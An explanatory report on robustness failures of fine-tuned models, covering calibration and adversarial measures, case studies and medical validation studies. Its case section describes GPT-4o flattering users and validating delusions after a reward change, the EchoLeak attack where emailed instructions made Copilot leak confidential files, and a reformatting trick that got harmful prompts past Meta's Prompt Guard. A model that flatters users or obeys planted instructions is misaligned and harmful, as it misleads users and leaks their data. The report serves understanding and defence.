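# Robustness failures of fine-tuned models in deployment, and the reliability they need

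## What fine-tuning is and what makes a model reliable

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already learned from a large, general collection of data, such as text or images. The original developer or a customer trains the model again on a smaller dataset so that it answers questions, sorts documents or reads medical scans. Most AI systems in use today are made this way. A fine-tuned model usually works well on data that resemble its training data, but it can have robustness failures, in which it does much worse because conditions have changed or someone is trying to make it fail.

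### From pre-training to a model in use

A neural network computes an output from an input through a long series of sums, whose adjustable coefficients are called parameters or weights. Training runs examples through the network, computes a number called the loss, which is higher when the outputs are worse, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Pre-training does this on broad data, before the model is adapted to a particular use. For an image model, it can involve sorting millions of photographs into thousands of categories. For a language model, it means predicting the next word, and a model with only this training does not work well as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large language model that has only been pre-trained. Given the opening "The president of the united states in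 2006 was", it answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

The simplest way to adapt a pre-trained model is full fine-tuning, which lets training change all of its weights. At the other extreme, linear probing freezes every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal representation of an image into a prediction. Linear probing takes far less compute, but Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* that it often fails to match full fine-tuning.

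Parameter-efficient fine-tuning aims for the accuracy of the first at something nearer the price of the second. The usual method for language models is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It leaves a pre-trained weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is very small. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a size used in OpenAI's GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights. With $r = 4$, $B$ and $A$ together hold 98,304, or one for every 1,536 in the original. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pre-trained model. After training, the developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$ so that the adapted model runs no slower than the original. For the 175-billion-parameter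 GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so many products can share one pre-trained model.

A model fine-tuned with LoRA can score the same on the new task as a fully fine-tuned one and still behave differently on other tasks. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the two methods perform equally on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but that LoRA trains less efficiently once the data exceed what its added matrices can hold. These comparisons rest mostly on loss for the kind of data in the training set. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that the two methods produce differently structured weight matrices, and that LoRA models forget less of what they learned in pre-training.

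Robustness experiments often use other parameter-efficient methods. Adapters insert small trainable layers between the existing ones, and BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists adapters as rarely used for language models and BitFit as historical, so some experimental results are for methods that few language model developers now use.

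Chat assistants go through a longer process, post-training, which Lambert divides into three methods. Instruction tuning shows the model examples of good answers. Preference tuning uses people's judgements of which of several answers is best. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and its scores guide the assistant's training. The newest method rewards the model for correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. Post-training also includes safety training, which teaches an assistant to refuse harmful requests. Writing instructions in a prompt is not post-training, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

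Sources differ on whether all this counts as fine-tuning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the term for instruction, preference and reasoning training alike. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's account of a model's training and testing) refers to "post-training and fine-tuning", as if they were separate. From here on, this report uses the term broadly, to cover both an assistant's post-training and a hospital's adaptation of an image model. Evidence about one may well not carry over to the other, so results that hold for only one are labeled.

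### Five properties, in one clinic

Take an image classifier in a clinic. It receives microscope images of lymph-node tissue and reports whether they show metastatic breast cancer, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers have a public dataset for this task, Camelyon17, with training images from three hospitals and test images from another. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, used it to measure five properties, which they chose with an eye to emerging regulation of AI. (They also average the five into a single score.)

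**Accuracy on familiar data** is the share of correct answers on new images from the hospitals that supplied the training images. Developers nearly always report it, but it is a good guide to the model's accuracy in the clinic only as long as the clinic resembles those hospitals.

**Shift robustness** is how much of that accuracy a model keeps under a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use. Corso and colleagues compute it as a ratio. If the classifier is right 95% of the time at the old hospitals and 76% at a new one, its shift robustness there is 76/95, or 0.80. A classifier that is right 60% of the time everywhere gets a perfect 1, so the ratio means little without the accuracy. Some studies instead use "effective robustness", which is how far a model lies above a line fitted through many models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data.

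**Adversarial robustness** is the same ratio for images that an attacker has altered. An adversarial example is a bounded change to the input that raises the model's loss, ideally as far as the bound allows:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} L(x', y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its true label, $L$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the largest change the attacker may make. The standard search method, projected gradient descent, finds the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step, moves the image back within the bound if the step went outside it, and repeats. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) reproduces the standard example, a photograph of a panda that a model labels a gibbon after a change too faint to see.

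An adversarial robustness figure is meaningful only alongside the attack used to measure it. Corso and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 3/255 of its range, while Li and colleagues allow 1/255, so their percentages are not comparable. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes another family of attacks, which set no limit on the size of the change and search for the smallest one that produces an error. Because a weak attack makes any model look strong, the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the accuracy that would survive a better attacker.

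**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

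$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works the sum for nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads. The same nine confidences could as well belong to nine tissue images:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.51 wrong, 0.58 right | 0.5450 | 0.5000 | 0.0450 |
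| 0.6–0.8 | 0.63 wrong, 0.64 right, 0.70 right, 0.78 right | 0.6875 | 0.7500 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.83 right, 0.85 right, 0.92 wrong | 0.8667 | 0.6667 | 0.2000 |

The error is 2/9 × 0.0450 + 4/9 × 0.0625 + 3/9 × 0.2000, or about 0.104. Perfect calibration would give 0. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error instead, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.20, in the top bin, which holds the cases a busy pathologist would be least inclined to check.

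The measure has known faults. It depends on how the predictions are binned. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give an error of about 0.18, or 0.24 if the prediction at exactly 0.70 is counted in the neighboring bin. A useless model can also have a low error. If 70% of images are healthy, a classifier that calls every image healthy with confidence 0.7 has an error of zero but finds no cancer.

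Miscalibration is often easy to reduce. Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident, and that dividing a network's raw output scores by one well-chosen number often corrects most of the overconfidence without changing any predicted class. Their method assumes that the data used to choose the number come from the same source as the data in deployment. A correction that the clinic fitted on the old hospitals' images may not hold at the new one.

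**Out-of-distribution detection** is recognising inputs that lie outside what the model was built to handle. If a technician loads a chest X-ray by mistake, neither "cancer" nor "no cancer" is a sensible output, and the system should raise a flag. A detector scores how unusual each input is. The simplest detector treats low model confidence as a sign that the input is unusual. Corso and colleagues tested detectors with satellite photographs, wildlife pictures and pure noise. They report the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. A wildlife picture is presumably easier to detect than a badly stained lymph node slide, so a high figure on this test may overstate how good the detector is.

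Papers use these terms inconsistently. *It Is All About Data* (2023) points out that "robustness" can mean stability under distribution shift, the ability to spot adversarial examples, or the ability to classify them correctly. Li and colleagues use "out-of-distribution robustness" for what this report calls shift robustness. Shifted inputs and out-of-distribution inputs need opposite responses in the clinic, where the classifier should read the slide from a new hospital but decline to read the X-ray.

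### Natural shift and attack

Natural shift is a change in a model's inputs that nobody designed to fool the model. For example, a clinic might open a second site with a different scanner, a laboratory might change its stain, or a lens might get dirty. Researchers often imitate a dirty lens by using a program to add blur or noise to images. This still counts as natural shift because they don't choose the blur or noise to fool the model.

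In an attack, someone searches for inputs that make the model fail. Suppose the classifier errs on one image in a thousand at the new site. That is 99.9% accuracy, which is excellent under natural shift, but an attacker who learns what kind of image causes the error can submit that kind every time. Average accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to harm under natural shift but a poor one under attack, where the harm depends on whether someone can produce the worst case. The motives for an attack are easier to see outside medicine. Malware writers, for example, alter their code until a detector classifies it as legitimate.

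How far the attacker gets depends on their access to the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) makes the usual distinction between white-box attackers, who know the model's design and weights, and black-box attackers, who do not. Attackers of fine-tuned models can fall between the two. If the clinic's classifier was fine-tuned from a pre-trained model that anyone can download, an attacker can develop attacks on that model and try them on the classifier, since attacks sometimes transfer between similar models.

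Language models also face attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Unlike small changes to an image's pixels, these attacks are hard to bound with an $\epsilon$, so tests of language models usually measure how often a specified set of attacks succeeds.

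### The model and the system around it

All five properties describe a model, while security belongs to the whole system in which the model runs. An insecure system can therefore contain a model that has all five properties, and a secure system can contain a model that lacks some of them. *Securing AI Systems* lists two remedies against adversarial examples, only one of which changes the model. Adversarial training adds such examples to the training data. Limiting how many inputs a user may submit leaves the model as fragile as before, but it slows down an attacker who needs thousands of tries.

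Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, from June 2026, describes two products with the same weights. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Fable 5 is on general release with additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 scores much like Mythos 5 when its safety classifiers do not trigger, and like Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, when they do. Testing the weights alone would not distinguish the two products.

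In the clinic, the surrounding system includes the pathologist. Guo and colleagues argue that a diagnostic network should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. The model's calibration then helps protect the patient, but only if a doctor is available to review the case. The system also has weaknesses that no measurement of the classifier would reveal, such as a shared password on the machine that stores the images. Corso and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, writing that it is hard to draw general conclusions about safety without the context in which a model operates.

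### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose the clinic's classifier misses a run of cancers after a change of scanner. A case report proves that this happened and may explain how, but it cannot give a rate, because nobody has counted the clinics where the same change did no harm. A study of many deployed or publicly released models can give a rate for those models, but they differ in so many ways that the study usually can't identify the cause. Isolating a cause requires an experiment that keeps the model and tissue the same and changes only the scanner. How much that cause matters in practice also depends on how often clinics change scanners, which the experiment does not measure. Studies that measure several properties of the same models can show whether a gain in one comes with a loss in another, at least on the tasks tested. A cost model calculates what follows from assumptions about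 prices and failures, so its results are only as reliable as those assumptions. Surveys record what people say, so if most hospitals report that they test their software at each new site, someone would still have to check the test records to confirm it.

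## Case reports: deployed systems that failed under shift or attack

In four of the seven cases below, conditions changed or the developer changed the model. In the other three, someone attacked the system or showed how to. Most of the accounts come from the companies that built the systems or the researchers who broke them. Only two cases, a ChatGPT update and a security filter from Meta, offer good evidence that fine-tuning helped cause the failure.

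### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught in time. Google built an image classifier to detect it in photographs of the back of the eye. The version its researchers published in 2016 was pre-trained on photographs of everyday objects, then trained further on about 128,000 retinal images. Before the system reached Thai clinics, Google and Thai researchers tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening program. It found 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the program's own graders found 74%. But the test used only photographs clear enough to grade.

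For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a system to grade retinal photographs for disease. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. In a bright room the patient's pupils shrink, so less light reaches the retina and the photograph comes out dim. Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable photograph had to see an eye specialist at another facility, and nurses objected when they could see no disease in a photograph the system had rejected. The system also needed an internet connection, and at one clinic a two-hour outage cut a day's screening from 200 patients to 100.

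A cautious classifier should decline to diagnose from a bad photograph. The system's high standard for photographs protected its accuracy, but it meant that patients whose photographs were rejected had to travel. The earlier test could not have revealed this problem because it left out the bad photographs. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes a rule change under which a specialist would review the ungradable photograph and the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to come in.

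A larger trial in the same national program ran until March 2020, with retina specialists re-reading every image as a safeguard. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. It caught 91% of those cases, compared with 85% for the specialists. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but that figure includes both people who had eye disease or poor eyesight and people whose photographs the system couldn't read.

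The causes Beede and colleagues observed were lighting, bandwidth and referral rules. They did not compare the classifier with one trained differently, so their study does not show that fine-tuning caused the failures. Darkening the rooms with curtains might have helped as much as using a better model.

### OpenAI's detector of AI-written text

On January 31, 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free tool that estimated whether an AI had written a passage. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes it as a language model fine-tuned on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. The human texts came from sources such as OpenAI's pre-training data, and the AI texts from many models, some built by other organizations.

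On what OpenAI called a "challenge set" of English passages, the detector flagged 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human ones. How far a teacher could trust a flag depends on how many students use AI. If $p$ is the share of essays that an AI wrote, then

$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{0.09\,(1-p)}{0.09\,(1-p) + 0.26\,p}$$

If AI wrote one in ten essays, 76% of the flags would fall on innocent students. Most flags would be correct only if AI wrote more than about 26% of the essays. The real figures may have been better, because ordinary essays may be easier to classify than a challenge set, and OpenAI set the public tool to flag a text only when the model was very confident.

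OpenAI listed the weaknesses on the day of release. The detector was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and worse in languages other than English, and people could evade it by editing the text. On inputs very different from its training data, it was sometimes extremely confident and wrong, which is a failure of calibration under distribution shift. OpenAI advised against using it as the main basis for a decision. On July 20, 2023, OpenAI withdrew the tool, citing a "low rate of accuracy".

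OpenAI's withdrawal of the detector is weak evidence that it got worse in use, because the notice gives no figures from those six months and the company had known about the 26% detection rate from the start. Performance may have declined somewhat, since new language models kept appearing and OpenAI had already found its previous detector much less reliable than this one on text from recent systems. OpenAI made the detector by fine-tuning, and the choice of training pairs determined which kinds of text resembled its training data. But OpenAI attributed the poor calibration to neural network classifiers in general, and published no comparison with a detector made another way.

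### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

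OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update. Each update to the model involves new post-training, including a reinforcement learning stage in which several reward signals score responses on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the handling of memory and used fresher data.

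An invented example shows how a new signal can change what a model learns. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.74. If the two signals carry equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.70, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI believes something like this happened. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

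Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations of skills and behavior. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compared a small group of users given the update with everyone else, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem, and no test that could block a launch measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and launched the update.

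The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal, namely whether people liked an answer soon after reading it. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company later added that many more people were asking for deeply personal advice than a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A model that people find pleasant in a brief test can still harm someone who consults it every day about a failing marriage.

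By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions.

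This is the clearest of the seven cases in which fine-tuning was a cause. The fault appeared with new post-training, and OpenAI responded by restoring the earlier model. There is much less evidence about which change in the post-training was to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results for versions of the model with one change removed at a time.

### Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones

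Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, started offering California passengers freeway trips in November 2025. Five months later, its cars began driving into roadworks. The first detailed account is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. In six incidents on April 11 and 19, 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of such closures. Then on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and into active roadworks. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes video of a Bay Area couple who said their Waymo had sped through a construction zone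 with police following.

Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles by updating their software. The new software recognized construction zones better and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also gave roadworks higher priority relative to other hazards, since some cars had apparently entered the closed lanes to avoid something else. Every driverless car had the update by June 29. Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on June 25, but *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) puts the start of a gradual return in late July.

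The failures came back in the fall, when Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven closed-lane incidents from October 1 to November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Jonathan Groveman, a department spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, pointed out that the new incidents followed the restrictions and corrective actions taken after May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city and recalled 4,488 vehicles. As of late November, it had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

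An earlier Waymo fix may have had the same weakness. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether a software update in late 2025 failed to make the cars wait for stopped school buses. Most of the violations took place after Waymo had reported the fix as complete.

This is consistent with Waymo's good crash record, most of which comes from other roads. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from an institute funded by insurers, reports 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The difference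 was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways during the period IIHS studied. Waymo likewise uses human crash rates on surface streets as its benchmark. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, added that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so some of those miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. By Waymo's account, the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so a crash rate would not include them, however close a car came to a road crew.

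Waymo has disclosed little about how it adapts its driving models. In a December 2025 blog post, it described a large foundation model, one part of which it trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. The cars run smaller models that learn from the large one. The July recall report names none of these models. It describes a system that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, did not recognize the roadworks, or both, and leaves the field for the cause blank. The first fault could lie in how the software plans a route and the second in how it interprets camera images. Without knowing which fault occurred, an outsider can't tell whether fine-tuning contributed to the failure.

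### Meta's Prompt Guard

In July 2024 Meta released Prompt Guard, a small model that screens text before it reaches a large language model. It labels each text as harmless, a prompt injection or a jailbreak, which is an attempt to make a model ignore its safety training. Meta made Prompt Guard by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model that Microsoft had pre-trained, and anyone could download both models.

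Within about a week, Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence, defeated the filter with a trivial formatting change. The large language model could still interpret the altered text, but Prompt Guard labeled it harmless. Robust Intelligence used the change to get 99.8% of 450 harmful prompts past the filter. By the definition in the previous section, Prompt Guard's adversarial robustness against this attack was close to zero.

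Priyanshu found the weakness by comparing the weights of Prompt Guard with those of the original mDeBERTa. A language model breaks text into pieces called tokens and stores a list of numbers for each one. For some of the most basic tokens, those numbers barely changed during Meta's fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to recognize attacks in ordinary formatting, but very little about the same attacks written with different tokens.

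This makes fine-tuning a likely cause, in that it left a gap. The comparison of weights doesn't prove it, since a token's weights can stay the same while later layers learn to use them differently. A stricter test would have been to fine-tune mDeBERTa again with reformatted attacks among the examples and see whether the gap closed. Robust Intelligence told Meta about the problem. To resist this kind of manipulation, Meta changed how the model splits text into tokens in the second version of Prompt Guard, released in April 2025.

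The attack defeated Prompt Guard, but a harmful prompt that gets past the filter still has to overcome the safety training of the model behind it. For a developer who had added the filter because that safety training was unreliable, it offered almost no protection against anyone who knew the attack. Publishing the weights made the attack easier to find, and also allowed an outsider to find and report it in days.

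### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, documents and chats. It runs on large language models from OpenAI that have had the usual post-training. When an employee asks a question, the system searches these sources for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Some passages may come from strangers, since anyone can email an employee.

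In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, the search retrieves the email, and the model follows the instructions as though they had come from the employee. It puts confidential material from the other retrieved passages into its answer, in a form that makes the employee's software send that material to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

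Microsoft had defenses at several of these steps, including restrictions on outside links and a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, but Aim Security showed how to bypass each one. It reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025, about five months before publication. Microsoft rated the flaw, known as EchoLeak, critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said that no customers had been affected.

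Fine-tuning was mostly background to the attack. Post-training makes a language model good at following instructions, and Copilot would be useless without that ability. The attack worked because the system gave the same model a stranger's text and the employee's private files, then let the model's answer trigger an outside connection. The attack would have been harder if the model had been better at ignoring instructions in retrieved text, or if the system had blocked the outgoing connection regardless of the model's output. Aim Security tested the product as a whole, so its results do not show how much difference a change in the model's training would have made.

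### The Binance theft of October 2026

In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported in November that the FBI had attributed the theft to North Korea. According to a Futurism article that month summarizing Binance's own investigation, the hackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element in the theft was the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to Binance. He thought the hackers could have carried out every other step without AI, so he did not consider the theft a new kind of crime, despite its size.

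Segal's argument is about novelty and doesn't settle whether the theft would have succeeded without the tool. If the hackers could have reached the same systems with a stolen password, the tool only saved them some work, but if it was the only way in, it mattered a great deal, even if the rest of the operation was conventional. The answer depends on what the tool had permission to do and what other routes the hackers had, which the company that lost the money is best placed to know.

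The case provides very little evidence about fine-tuning. An attacker who controls a company's AI tool can misuse whatever access the company has given the tool, and limits on that access would reduce the damage whether or not the underlying model was robust.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "setting" means that the system contained a fine-tuned model but the known causes lay elsewhere.

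| Case | What changed, or who attacked | Who noticed | Response | Part played by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's eye screening | Bright rooms, poor photographs, slow internet | Researchers who watched nurses at work | New rules for referrals | Setting |
| OpenAI's text detector | Text unlike the training data | OpenAI, before release | Withdrawal after six months | Created the detector; unclear whether it caused the errors |
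| GPT-4o update | OpenAI's own changes to training | Users and OpenAI, within days | Return to the previous version | Cause |
| Waymo on freeways | Roadworks and closed lanes | Waymo, passengers and California's regulator | Software update, then no freeway driving | Not disclosed |
| Prompt Guard | A researcher, by reformatting text | The same researcher | New method of splitting text in version 2 | Likely cause |
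| EchoLeak | Researchers, by email | The same researchers | Repair on Microsoft's servers | Setting |
| Binance | Hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea | Binance's investigators traced the hijacking | Investigation | Unknown |

### Limits of incident reports

Companies and researchers choose most of what the public learns about failures. Waymo had to file its recall reports, but OpenAI explained its reward signals voluntarily, after users had noticed the flattery. A bank whose document classifier starts making mistakes after someone redesigns a form has little reason to tell anyone. The attack cases are also biased, because Robust Intelligence and Aim Security sold protection for AI systems and so had a commercial reason to find and publicize striking weaknesses in well-known products. Their findings can be accurate and still give a poor idea of which weaknesses are common.

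Incident reports also tend to lack a denominator. Waymo listed thirteen events in April and May 2026, but it did not tell NHTSA how many times its cars had driven past freeway roadworks safely. Crash statistics have the same problem because, as IIHS points out, companies with self-driving cars must report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

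Even the count of failures can mislead. To compare Waymo with human drivers, the IIHS researchers first had to remove hundreds of duplicate records. They then discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes, for example because a human had been driving or no real crash had occurred. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Adding up the original reports would have made self-driving cars look far more dangerous than they were. AI systems in offices and hospitals have no comparable public database of failures.

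Several rates in these cases have denominators because someone set out to count the inputs. Beede and colleagues knew how many photographs the nurses had submitted, OpenAI how many passages were in its test, and Robust Intelligence how many prompts it had tried.

The most serious gap in the evidence on whether fine-tuning makes models fragile is the lack of a comparison with the model before tuning. Of the seven cases, Priyanshu's comparison of Prompt Guard's weights with those of its pre-trained original comes closest. OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o, but that version had also been through post-training. In some cases, a comparison with the untuned model wouldn't make sense. The network behind Google's eye screening could not grade retinas before Google fine-tuned it, so there was no earlier accuracy to compare with its accuracy in a badly lit room. It would be more useful to fine-tune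 the same network in two ways and test both versions on the same dim photographs.

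## Observational studies: models in use and fine-tunes in public release

Observational studies test models that already exist. Medical studies test the same model at different hospitals or in different years. Audits of public language models compare a fine-tuned model with a general model from the same family. Nearly all of the seven cases above lacked this comparison.

### Chest X-ray models in new hospitals

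A well-known early study only partly belongs in this section, because its researchers trained their own networks. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues took a network pre-trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They kept the Indiana X-rays out of the pneumonia training.

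They measured each network's AUC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Source of training X-rays | AUC on new X-rays from that source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
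| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The other two were in Indiana, for the networks trained at a single hospital. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to detect a modest loss.

The largest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815, is partly due to an inflated first figure. At Mount Sinai 34% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, against about 1% at NIH, so a network could do well on the mixed test set by identifying the hospital each X-ray came from. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both places. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the frame. When they tested the jointly trained network on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733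 at NIH, no better than in Indiana, so it had not become much worse at reading X-rays when it moved.

A model can also lose accuracy over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) retested an existing network on a larger and more recent set of X-rays, and the network's AUC on standard images fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The researchers looked at the dates of the images and at the patients' vaccination status, age, sex and severity of illness, but concluded only that poor generalization might explain the drop.

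### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a penalized logistic regression, a formula that gives fixed weights to facts about the patient, adds them up and converts the total into a risk. It was not a neural network and had no pre-training or fine-tuning, so it helps show whether such losses occur only in fine-tuned models.

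*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Part of that gap comes from a disagreement about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in the definition of sepsis.

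Comparisons within a single study avoid most of this problem. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from eleven sites and got an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. A single team had studied nine of those sites, all hospitals in one network, and their AUCs still ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest came from the hospitals with the most sepsis, where about 12% of patients had it. The team suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less seriously ill (Michigan Medicine, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). AUCs in other published evaluations range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*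 (2026).

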